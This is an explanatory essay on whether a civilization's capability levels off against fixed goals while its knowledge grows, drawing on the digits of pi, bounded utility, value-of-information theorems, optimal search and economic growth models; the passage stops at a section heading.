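# Whether Capability Levels Off Relative to Fixed Goals While Knowledge Grows Without End

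## What would it mean for capability to level off while knowledge keeps growing?

A civilization that never stops making discoveries may still reach a point where new ones do little for anything it cares about. Philosophers and economic theorists study whether such a point exists and what could postpone it forever. They draw on rational choice theory, models of how people search for ideas, physics, and evidence about what people want. For example, people already know far more digits of pi than anyone can use.

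### The digits of pi

In 1853 William Shanks, a schoolmaster in an English mining town, published pi to 607 decimal places, and in 1873 he extended it to 707. He worked by hand, and by one estimate the full calculation would fill more than 5,000 pages. Nobody needed the result, but Shanks wanted to make something original and fill his free time, as Samora recounts in *The Afterlife of Pi* (2026).

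Computers have since calculated many more digits of pi. Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a log kept by the maker of the program used for most recent records, lists 22.5 trillion digits by Peter Trueb in November 2016 and 300 trillion by a team at Linus Media Group in April 2025. The record is now 314 trillion. According to ScienceAlert, it was announced in December 2025 by StorageReview, a publication that tests data-centre hardware. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports that the calculation took nearly 110 days on a single server.

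NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses fifteen decimals of pi for its most accurate work, steering spacecraft between planets. Rayman (2016), its former chief engineer for mission operations, explained why in *How Many Decimals of Pi Do We Really Need?* using a circle 64 billion kilometres across, centred on Earth and reaching beyond the most distant spacecraft, Voyager 1. With fifteen decimals, the calculated circumference is wrong by about 1.5 centimetres. Thirty-seven decimals would give the circumference of the known universe to within the width of a hydrogen atom. Rayman updated the article in March 2026 and kept the figure at fifteen, although the record for computed digits had grown about fourteenfold since late 2016.

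Each further decimal of pi divides the largest possible error by ten. In an example from Scientific American's *How Much Pi Do You Need?*, a builder who used 3.14159 to order fencing for a round pool with a radius of 100 metres would come up half a millimetre short. All the decimals after the fifteenth, taken together, can improve the accuracy of Rayman's circumference by at most 1.5 centimetres. Because that limited improvement is spread over infinitely many digits, the gains have to shrink.

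The 314-trillion-digit run had a practical use, but the digits it produced did not. Micron, which made the storage drives, took the run as a demonstration of "predictable performance at scale", and StorageReview itself describes the modern race as an "infrastructure flex". So research can add to what people are able to do even when the truths it finds add nothing. Judging whether knowledge has stopped being useful therefore requires separating the usefulness of the findings from the usefulness of the work that produced them.

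### Why mathematics does not run out

Pi's digits never end, but one short program can keep printing them. Mathematics as a whole is endless in a stronger sense. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, which a computer can check mechanically. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Mathematicians can add such a statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has unsettled statements of its own, and so does every later extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that a statement unprovable in one system is always provable in some other, so the theorem does not establish, as is often thought, that some truths lie beyond all proof. It does imply that no finite set of axioms settles every question,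 so there will always be room for new principles as well as new theorems. Calude (2018), in *Dyson Statements that Are Likely to Be True but Unprovable*, notes that the true statements a given system cannot prove form a large set by both topological and probabilistic measures.

The physicist Freeman Dyson went further and argued that science is inexhaustible because it includes mathematics, which is inexhaustible. Fallis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, found the argument strange coming from Dyson, who also insisted that scientific theories make testable predictions about the physical world. The objection seems right. An endless supply of theorems might not change any testable prediction, and it is hard to see how such theorems would help people build or cure anything, though they would still be worth having for someone who simply wanted to know.

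### Knowledge, capability and goals

In what follows, *knowledge* means the truths, proofs, designs and methods that a civilization has found and can use. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a narrower notion, technology, as the sum of "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information". Under this definition, language and double-entry bookkeeping are technologies, while a tractor is an object that embodies one. The 700th decimal of pi is knowledge, but hardly technology. *Capability* is what a civilization can bring about with its knowledge and resources. Bostrom points out that a society may obtain a capability and leave it idle.

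A *final goal* is something people value for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A navigator wants decimals of pi to get a spacecraft to Saturn, while Shanks came closer to wanting the decimals themselves.

A *utility function* u gives each outcome x a number u(x) showing how well it meets a given set of goals. It is bounded if u(x) can never exceed some fixed number M. Suppose an engineer cares only whether a probe passes within two centimetres of its target. The engineer's utility function has two values, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so it is bounded. Someone who thinks each additional happy life is worth as much as the one before has an unbounded utility function.

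The distinction between bounded and unbounded utilities only makes sense if the numbers represent more than a ranking. For example, the utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on grow without end, but replacing each number n with n/(n + 1) gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which rank the outcomes in the same order but never reach 1. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, ruled out such replacements by tying utilities to choices between gambles. If a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then the utility of B is exactly halfway between the utilities of A and C. Only the zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature scales, and changing them can't make an unbounded function bounded.

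*Saturation* is the state in which more knowledge adds nothing or almost nothing to how well a civilization can meet given goals. The *ceiling* is the highest level of goal satisfaction that any amount of knowledge could allow. A ceiling can exist even if the utility function is unbounded. For example, suppose utility grows without limit as the number of happy lives increases, but the resources within reach can support at most a trillion such lives, however cleverly people use them. The ceiling is then a trillion happy lives.

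### The technological completion conjecture

In a 2009 paper, Bostrom proposed the well-known *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that as long as research and development do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares these capabilities to a box of large but finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. The way one pours determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if one keeps pouring.

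On this view, funding choices affect the order and timing of inventions much more than which inventions are eventually made. The delays can be long, as with wheeled luggage, which appeared only in the 1970s although people had had wheels and luggage for thousands of years.

The words "important" and "basic" matter because without them the claim is far stronger and probably false. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, drops both words and so covers every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. Taken literally, that includes a separate music box for every possible tune, and there are more possible tunes than any civilization could work through.

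Bostrom doesn't define "basic" or "important" where he states the conjecture, but their effect is fairly clear. If only basic capabilities count, the ability to reproduce recorded sound is listed once and the individual tunes are left out. If only important ones count, the list also excludes things nobody has reason to want, such as a machine for finding still more decimals of pi. Without some such restriction, it is hard to see why the box should be finite, as the sand analogy requires. But a capability has to be important *to* someone, and if discoveries keep changing what people find important, the box grows while it is being filled.

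Bostrom also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible with the available materials, yet too hard to develop even with indefinitely long effort. Or an important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues in other areas. Bostrom replies to this second worry that general advances in tools and understanding eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. That seems persuasive for technologies that people merely overlook, but less so for one that a government permanently forbids. Bostrom himself considers the possibility of a very stable political system, maintained by surveillance, that chooses to preserve the status quo.

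Research might also stop. This wouldn't refute the conjecture, which is conditional on research continuing, but the conjecture would no longer give any reason to expect the box to fill. In all these situations, capability levels off because a civilization has got stuck, with useful things still out of reach. Capability can also level off because little of use remains to find, and people living in the civilization might find it hard to tell which had happened.

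In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom calls the end state *technological maturity*, in which a civilization's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. A mature civilization could still gain knowledge, for example by proving theorems indefinitely. The definition also leaves open how high the maximum is. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, argues that technology must eventually reach a fundamental limit and that alien technology may be fairly mundane. Part of its evidence is that growth in the performance of the world's fastest supercomputers is flattening. This is weak evidence for a low limit because, as the paper concedes, a slowdown in one industry could easily be temporary. But the paper does illustrate that a civilization could be technologically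 mature and still be far less powerful than science fiction suggests.

### Four ways the best option can improve

Productivity and control over nature are mostly means, so a civilization might saturate its final goals long before technological maturity. To see when that happens, it helps to have some notation. Let K(t) be the stock of knowledge at time t, and suppose that K(t) only grows. Together with a given set of resources, this knowledge opens up a set of options, A(t). If u is the utility function, then the quantity of interest is

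V(t) = the highest value of u(a) among all options a in A(t),

which is the utility of the best option open to the civilization at time t. (If the results of an option are uncertain, u(a) is its expected utility. If the options get better and better with no best one among them, V(t) is the smallest number that none of them exceeds.)

V(t) measures the best option available to a civilization, whether or not anyone takes it. It can never fall, because new knowledge adds options and takes none away. A civilization that dislikes what it has learned can always ignore it and act as it would have before. This is an idealization in at least two ways. Societies do forget things, and Bostrom mentions regions that have regressed for long periods. V(t) also treats a civilization as a single chooser, but among rival groups the discovery of a new weapon can leave everybody worse off. Bostrom avoids calling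 the growth of technological capability "progress" partly because greater capability is not guaranteed to make things go better.

A quantity that never falls must either approach a finite limit or eventually pass every finite number. Both cases can be divided further, and the table gives a simple formula for each subcase. Knowledge grows by one unit per year, so t counts both years and units of knowledge.

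| What happens to V(t) | Formula | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches its ceiling | 10t, up to a maximum of 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Approaches its ceiling for ever | 100t / (t + 10) | 9.1 | 50 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Grows without limit, ever more slowly | 10 log₂(1 + t) | 10 | 34.6 | 66.6 | 99.7 | 132.9 |
| Grows without limit at a steady pace | 10t | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

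It is hard to tell from a civilization's history which row it is in. For the first ten years, steady growth looks identical to growth that is about to hit a ceiling. After a thousand years, a civilization approaching a ceiling of 100 has reached 99.0, and one whose growth is slowing but has no ceiling has reached 99.7. The next unit of knowledge adds about 0.001 to the first civilization's capability and 0.014 to the second's, so both would probably report that discovery was no longer worthwhile. Yet over the following 9,000 years the first gains 0.9 and the second gains 33, so shrinking returns are weak evidence of a ceiling.

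If the stock of knowledge doubled every year instead of growing by one unit, V(t) in the logarithmic row would climb at a steady yearly pace, because each doubling adds about 10. In the rows with a ceiling, faster growth in knowledge would bring V(t) close to 100 sooner but can't push it past 100.

Pi can illustrate every row of the table, depending on what someone wants from its digits. A navigator who needs Rayman's circumference to within two centimetres reaches the ceiling at the fifteenth decimal. A perfectionist who wants the smallest possible error keeps approaching a ceiling without reaching it, with each decimal worth roughly a tenth of the one before. For a record-hunter who values every doubling of the known digits equally, the climb from 22.5 trillion to 314 trillion was worth just under four doublings, and utility grows without limit but more and more slowly per digit. Someone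 who values every new digit equally gains at a steady pace for as long as there is room to store the digits. All four have the same knowledge, so the first question about any claim that capability will level off is which goals it refers to.

The goals themselves may also change. V(t) as defined above uses a single utility function for all time, but a civilization whose discoveries gave it new final goals would be changing that function. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that solving problems always leads to new ones. Shanks's digits may be a small example. Samora describes how the mathematician Augustus De Morgan counted the 607 decimals of 1853 and noticed that 7 came up only 44 times, where an even spread would give about 61. This raised the question of whether the shortage was a fact about pi or just chance. Nobody could have wanted to know why there were so few sevens until somebody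 had worked out the digits. But it is not obvious whether De Morgan had acquired a new goal or had only applied an old one, curiosity, to something new.

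## If goals are fixed and bounded, why must the gains from knowledge shrink?

Suppose a civilization never changes its goals, can score at most 100 points on them, and now scores 60. Suppose also that it can ignore anything it learns without losing points. However many discoveries it makes, only a limited number can add more than a little to its score. The proof has three steps.

The civilization can ignore what it learns, so a discovery can raise V(t), the utility of its best option, or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

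All future gains together come to at most 40 points. Each gain starts from the level the previous one reached, so the running total is always the current level minus 60, and the level can't pass 100. V(t) therefore approaches a limit, which may be below 100 if the civilization never finds the best options.

It follows that only a few gains can be large. With 40 points left, at most four future gains can be 10 points or more. In general, if M is the ceiling and e is any positive size, the number of future gains of size e or more is at most (M − V(t)) / e. For gains of a hundredth of a point, the limit is 4,000. If the civilization makes infinitely many discoveries, at most 4,000 of them can add that much, and the rest must each add less.

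This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the discoveries are about. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises: that the goals stay fixed, that there is a ceiling, or that people can ignore knowledge without any loss.

### Why free information helps on average

Some discoveries give people a new option, such as a vaccine. Others show which existing option is best, and these can lower what people expect to achieve. Suppose a farmer thinks rain and drought are equally likely. Wheat would yield 100 in rain and nothing in drought, while a hardier crop would yield 40 either way. The farmer plans to plant wheat and expects a yield of 50. If a reliable forecast then predicts drought, the farmer switches to the hardier crop and expects only 40. The best available option now has a lower expected yield than before, which seems to contradict the first step of the proof.

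The solution is to judge the forecast before it arrives. Half the time it will predict rain and the farmer will get 100, and half the time it will predict drought and the farmer will get 40. The average is 70, more than the 50 the farmer expects without a forecast.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally: free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, as judged beforehand. Suppose an inquiry has possible findings e₁, e₂ and so on. Then

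- the value of deciding now is the maximum over acts a of Σ Pr(eₖ) × EU(a given eₖ), and
- the value of learning first is Σ Pr(eₖ) × the maximum over acts a of EU(a given eₖ).

Someone who learns before deciding can choose a different act for each possible finding, or the same act every time if that is best, while someone who decides now must choose one act for all of them. So learning first can't be worse. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sums up the proof by observing that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that learning first is strictly better if there is any chance the finding will affect the decision.

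Others had the idea before Good. Skyrms found a version in two unpublished manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

Good's theorem repairs the first step of the proof. It applies to how well the civilization should expect to do, judging from today, if it decides with the knowledge it will have at time t, rather than to how good the best option looks after each piece of news. This expected value never falls as t increases and can't exceed the ceiling, so the other two steps still hold.

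### The value of perfect information

Suppose there are two equally likely states and three possible acts. Act A yields 100 in the first state and 0 in the second, B does the reverse, and C yields 60 in both. Without further information, A and B are each worth 50 on average, so C is the best choice. Someone who knew the state would always get 100. The difference, 40, is the *value of perfect information*, and no evidence about the state can be worth more.

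Suppose a signal names the correct state with probability q. Following the signal yields 100q on average and ignoring it yields 60, so the signal is worth 100q − 60, or zero if that is negative.

| Accuracy of the signal | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the signal | 0 | 0 | 20 | 35 | 39 | 40 |

Once a signal is 99% accurate, all the further research in the world can add only one more point to this decision.

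In this table the more accurate signal is always at least as valuable. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the mathematician David Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if people can do at least as well with the first as with the second in every decision problem, whatever their goals. This is true exactly when people could imitate the second experiment by adding random noise to the results of the first. For example, someone with the 95% signal can turn it into an 80% signal by rolling a die and reversing the report whenever a six comes up. Blackwell (1951) proved the full equivalence only for problems with two possible states, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof.

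Many experiments can't be ranked in this way. Suppose one person has bet that a hidden die shows an even number and another has bet that it shows more than three. Each wants a different fact, and neither fact is a noisy version of the other. So which of two discoveries is more useful often depends on people's goals. But adding to a stock of knowledge never makes it less informative, because people can ignore the addition, so the first step of the proof holds for any set of goals.

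### When a little information is worth nothing

In the example above, a signal that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, although it is evidence. After hearing it, a person thinks the state it indicates is 60% likely, which makes the matching act worth 60, no better than C. C is a best choice whenever the probability of the first state is between 40% and 60%, and a signal this weak never moves a person's estimate outside that range.

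The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this is a common situation. Under fairly mild-looking conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If information is useful at all, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range before the ceiling makes returns fall. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) explains that, among other consequences, people will not buy information in small quantities and will tend to specialize in producing it.

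Chade and Schlee point out that the result can fail if two acts are equally good to begin with, because then the slightest evidence can make one better than the other. Without act C, A and B would both be worth 50, and a signal of accuracy 0.51 would be worth 1 point.

The kind of information people get also matters. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, showed that if people can choose the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount has positive value. For example, a test that reveals the true state 3% of the time and otherwise gives a blank result carries about as much information as the 60% signal, by a standard measure based on Shannon entropy. But the test is worth 1.2 points (3% of 40), while the 60% signal is worth nothing.

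A civilization whose recent discoveries have been useless has not necessarily reached a plateau. Its evidence may fall just short of changing any decision, in which case slightly more could be very valuable.

### When the gains arrive

The proof limits the number of large gains but not their timing. A civilization could stay at 60 for ten thousand years and then jump to 99 with a single discovery. The gains don't have to come in order of size, so the largest could be the last.

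Even repeating the same test can give uneven gains. Suppose people in the example can run as many independent tests as they like, each with an accuracy of 0.6. The first, third and fifth tests add nothing, while the second adds 4.8 points, the fourth about 3.5 and the sixth about 2.8. Two results that agree make one state about 69% likely, which is enough to justify giving up the safe act C. A third result can at most make two acts equally good, so it never improves the choice. If the tests were cheap, someone who stopped after the first because it added nothing would be making a mistake.

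Each further pair of these tests, though, adds less than the last. In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) found that in problems with finitely many states and acts, the value of one more independent signal eventually falls exponentially. An extra signal is eventually worth more when the signals are poor than when they are good, presumably because a hundred poor signals leave more to learn than a hundred good ones, which have nearly settled the question.

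This theorem is much stronger than the convergence argument because it gives a rate of decline. But it applies only to repeated evidence about a single question with a fixed list of acts. A civilization also finds new acts and moves on to new questions, and the theorem doesn't rule out a large gain from one of those after a long period of small gains.

### Costly and harmful information

Good's theorem depends on several assumptions, some of which Skyrms illustrates with examples. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it beforehand to check that it is dry. The test gives him the answer but uses up the match he needed. The theorem also assumes that people expect to respond sensibly to what they learn. A prisoner who knew that his captor would make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment showed would have no reason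 to want the experiment.

A stranger exception depends on how people ought to choose. *Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how good the news would be if you learned that you had performed them. Suppose a very good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would also take a visible $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms argues that the theorist will refuse a free look inside before choosing. Anyone who knows what is in the box does better by also taking the $1,000, and being someone who takes both is evidence that the box is empty.

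Wheeler describes a common view among Bayesians that supposed exceptions to Good's theorem merely involve a hidden drawback of learning. That seems right for Costello's match, since testing the match used it up. The view is less helpful when information harms people by changing what *others* do. Suppose neighbours agree to share the losses if any of their houses burns down. If everybody learned in advance whose house would burn, the others would refuse to share the loss, and people who dislike risk would have been better off if nobody had found out.

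If knowledge can do harm, the number of large gains is no longer limited, even though the ceiling remains. Suppose a new weapon lowers a civilization's score by 10 points, a new defence restores them, and the cycle repeats forever. The civilization makes infinitely many 10-point gains without ever rising above its ceiling. The same thing happens if the world keeps getting worse for reasons unrelated to knowledge, as when bacteria evolve resistance to each new antibiotic. In both cases discovery remains valuable forever, because people need it to offset new losses.

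### When to stop looking

Research uses resources, so a sensible civilization may stop doing it before reaching its ceiling. If research used none, even a tiny gain would be worth pursuing, such as a slightly higher chance of success for an agent that is never quite certain of it.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out when to stop searching. In his model, Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She knows what each box costs to open and the odds of what is inside. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward she finds. Weitzman showed that she should give each box a *reservation price*, the reward in hand at which she would be indifferent between opening that box and leaving it closed. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best reward so far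 exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

If a box contains a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and opening it uses up c, its reservation price is R − c/p. Suppose a research project uses up 0.02 points and has a 1% chance of reaching the full 100. Its reservation price is 100 − 0.02/0.01 = 98. A civilization at 97 would gain 3 points if the project succeeded, so the expected gain is 0.03 and the project is worth trying. At 99 the expected gain is 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 points the project uses up.

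The stopping point is very sensitive to the odds of success. At a 10% chance, the project would be worth trying up to 99.8, but at 0.1% only up to 80. Below one in 5,000, it wouldn't be worth trying even from zero. So a civilization could rationally stop far below its ceiling because the remaining improvements were too hard to find.

Weitzman's rule also affects the order in which gains arrive. In one of his examples, a company can develop one or both of two production methods but will use only one. The alpha method costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The omega method costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should try omega first, because starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is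 worth 55.9. The company can then skip alpha if omega succeeds and develop it if omega fails. So good searchers try some long shots early, which is a reason to expect fewer big surprises late in the search, at least among projects that people already know about.

But Pandora knows the odds for every box and has a complete list of boxes. Weitzman acknowledged that his model leaves out learning about the odds and the arrival of new opportunities. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) extended the reservation-price rule to many cases in which people learn the odds as they search.

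Learners can still stop too early through bad luck. Suppose a civilization at 70 knows that its projects, costing 0.02 points each, all have the same chance of reaching 100. It thinks that chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Each failure makes the lower figure more probable, and after 282 failures in a row the expected gain from another attempt drops below the cost, so the civilization should give up. But even if the true chance is 1%, about 6% of such civilizations would fail 282 times in a row and stop at 70, despite acting rationally. This also assumes that people have already thought of the right projects, which they often haven't for the most important discoveries.

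### Past announcements that discovery was nearly over

Could anyone know that little remains to be found? The best-known announcement of this kind came from the American physicist Albert Michelson, in a speech at the University of Chicago in July 1894. In the printed version, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he wrote that it "seems probable that most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established". He also included the famous remark that future truths are to be found in the sixth decimal place, but attributed it to an unnamed "eminent physicist". He had begun by warning that it is never safe to say that physics has no more marvels in store.

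He also expected the demand for precision to keep growing. He said in 1894 that an error of a thousandth of an inch had mattered only in scientific measurement twenty years earlier, but could now decide whether an engine worked. So Michelson thought physics was still useful even though its basic principles were mostly complete.

Within three years of the speech, physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. Even so, in his 1903 book *Light Waves and Their Uses*, Michelson dropped most of his earlier caution and wrote that "the more important fundamental laws and facts of physical science have all been discovered". He expected precise measurements to reveal exceptions to these laws, but he thought the exceptions would almost always lead to additional laws without overturning the old ones.

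Michelson pointed to the right place to look but misjudged what people would find there. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity. In Weitzman's terms, relativity and quantum mechanics were boxes that nobody had yet listed, so Michelson could not have given them any odds.

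The science journalist John Horgan made a more careful prediction in his 1996 book *The End of Science*. He argued that scientists would make no more discoveries about nature as great as evolution, relativity, quantum mechanics or the big bang. They would mostly fill in details, and some remaining mysteries, such as how life began, might be unsolvable. Horgan exempted applied science, which he thought too hard to predict.

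Many scientists thought he was wrong. At a panel that November, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould called the thesis "ridiculous", and the physicist Edward Witten predicted that the next 35 years would be among the greatest in the history of theoretical physics. When the book was reissued in 2015, Horgan answered the title question of *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?* with "Hell no". He did concede that one discovery came close to refuting him, the late-1990s finding that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

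Horgan says in *The End of Physics?* that he bet $1,000 in 2002 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory by 2020, and he won. In an interview for Flux's *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026), thirty years after his book came out, he still refused to retract it and said science was in even worse shape than he had anticipated. But he also saw a few reasons to hope for revolutionary advances.

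It is hard to say whether Horgan has been right so far, because the answer depends largely on what counts as a revolution. In *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against “consilience”* (2021), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne offered dark energy and the Higgs boson as counterexamples, but acknowledged that someone could deny they were "fundamental". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, more sympathetic, suggested on her blog Backreaction (2018) that people resent Horgan for making a gloomy prediction that came true. Thirty years is also a fairly short time to judge by. About 220 years passed between Newton's *Principia* and Einstein's first paper on relativity, and for most of that time a physicist who predicted no revolution in mechanics would have looked right.

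Even if Horgan is right, that doesn't imply saturation, because a civilization could know all the fundamental laws of physics and still have most of its useful medicines and machines left to invent.

These two predictions suggest that experts in a field can't reliably estimate the odds used in Weitzman's rule. Michelson was among the best experimental physicists of his time, and he became more confident while the evidence against him was accumulating. But two predictions aren't enough to show how often such announcements fail, and people probably remember the embarrassing ones best.

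The cost of research can also change quickly. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, names Horgan among those who thought science was in decline, and argues that AI is changing the situation because it can do things human researchers can't, even in groups. If AI made the project in the earlier example a hundred times cheaper, with the same 1% chance of success, it would be worth trying up to 99.98 instead of 98. A civilization that had sensibly stopped at 98 would have good reason to start looking again, although it could still never gain more than two points.

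## How much does the best available method improve as ideas multiply?

Unlike Pandora, researchers seldom know the odds for every box. But economists can still model how the best idea found so far would improve if each new idea were a random draw from a fixed set of possibilities. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses such a model to explain why the number of patents per year and the growth rate of productivity in the United States both stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

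### The best of many draws

In Kortum's model, an idea is a way of making a product, and its quality is a random number. Producers use only the best idea so far and never forget it, so a new idea matters only if it is better.

How quickly the record rises depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how likely very high-quality ideas are. The table shows the expected quality of the best idea for four tails.

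| Distribution | Chance that an idea beats quality x | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 − x | 0.909 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Also at most 1, but very few ideas come close | (1 − x)¹⁰ | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | e⁻ˣ | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 1/x² (for x of at least 1) | 5.7 | 56 | 1,770 |

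With the uniform distribution, a thousand ideas bring a civilization within 0.1% of the ceiling, and the next 999,000 add only 0.001. The distribution in the second row has the same ceiling, but ideas near it are so rare that even a million ideas bring the civilization only about three-quarters of the way there. The exponential distribution has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in ideas adds only about 2.3 to the value of the best one. With the Pareto distribution, every hundredfold increase in ideas makes the best one ten times better.

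If the total number of ideas grows by 4% a year, the best idea in the Pareto row improves by about 2% a year forever. In the exponential row, it gains about 0.04 each year, which is a shrinking percentage of what the civilization already has.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the model, proves that only a Pareto distribution turns a constant flow of patents into steady percentage growth. Such growth requires the average patent to improve on the previous record by the same percentage, however high that record is. With a Pareto exponent of 2, an idea that beats the record has a one in four chance of at least doubling it, whether the record is 5 or 5,000. In the exponential case, that chance is about 5% when the record is 3 and less than one in a million when it is 14.

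Even a Pareto tail doesn't guarantee endless growth, because research takes people away from production. Kortum notes that if the population stopped growing, people in his model economy would eventually choose not to do research, and productivity would stop rising. This resembles Weitzman's stopping rule, except that here the possible value of an unopened box has no upper limit.

### Why patent counts can't reveal a ceiling

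The best of K independent draws is equally likely to be any one of them, so the Kth idea has a 1/K chance of setting a record, whatever the distribution. After K ideas, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, or roughly the natural logarithm of K plus 0.58. That gives 2.9 records after ten ideas, 7.5 after a thousand and 14.4 after a million. The exponential row of the table has the same numbers because each record there exceeds the previous one by 1 on average.

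If the total number of ideas grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of new records per year settles at a constant. This seems to fit the history Kortum wanted to explain, since American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But Kortum points out that essentially any search distribution would fit the patent figures equally well. A civilization whose productivity was approaching a ceiling would file as many patents a year as one whose productivity doubled every few decades, and the two would differ only in the size of their improvements.

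### Combining ideas

Many inventions combine older ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, brought together movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared this process to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get new ones. Because the number of possible combinations grows so fast, he thought the ultimate limit on growth was people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones. The economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of these combinations would be as unappealing as chicken ice cream.

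*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) combines Weitzman's recombination of ideas with Kortum's random draws. If people know N ingredients, and a recipe can include or leave out each one, there are 2 to the power N possible recipes. Each recipe has its own random quality, so one more ingredient doubles the number of draws. Under the exponential distribution, each doubling adds about 0.69 to the quality of the best recipe. That quality therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, and if the number grows by 2% a year, so does quality. Jones gets this steady growth from a thin-tailed distribution, whereas Kortum needed a fat-tailed one.

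| Ingredients | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes | 1,024 | about a million | about a trillion | about 10²⁴ |
| Best recipe, exponential | 7.5 | 14.4 | 28.3 | 56.0 |
| Shortfall from the ceiling of 1, uniform | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²⁴ |

If the distribution of recipe quality has a ceiling, a civilization's capability levels off even with recombination, which only makes the plateau arrive sooner. In the uniform case, going from 20 ingredients to 40 multiplies the number of recipes by about a million but improves the best one by less than a millionth.

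Even when quality has no ceiling, its growth depends on the tail of the distribution. Jones shows that a normal distribution also gives steady growth, at half the growth rate of ingredients. If the logarithm of quality is normally distributed, growth keeps accelerating. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, has such a thin tail that quality rises by only a fixed amount per year, even as recipes multiply combinatorially. Percentage growth therefore falls towards zero.

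Researchers also have to find the good recipes, and nobody could test 10²⁴ of them one by one, which was Weitzman's point about processing. Jones suggests that researchers can discard bad combinations quickly, much as chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line of play. They could plausibly reject chicken ice cream this way, but they would also discard good ideas that look absurd. Recipes that share many ingredients may also be similar in quality, a difficulty Jones leaves for future work. If swapping one ingredient out of eighty barely matters, 2⁸⁰ recipes offer far fewer than 2⁸⁰ independent chances of a breakthrough.

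The two models make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's, a constant number of valuable new ideas is enough for steady growth because each is a large improvement, while in Jones's the number has to grow exponentially because each improvement is small. Patent figures since 1985 fit Jones's model better. The US patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, including those to foreigners. Changes in the law may explain part of the rise, but a separate count of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones, grew more than twentyfold over about a century. That count was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002.

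The rising count is evidence of how fast the draws are multiplying. By itself it is not evidence about the tail, because the chance of a record is 1/K for every distribution. Jones infers a thin tail by combining the patent figures with the fact that productivity growth did not rise sharply.

### Why research needs ever more effort

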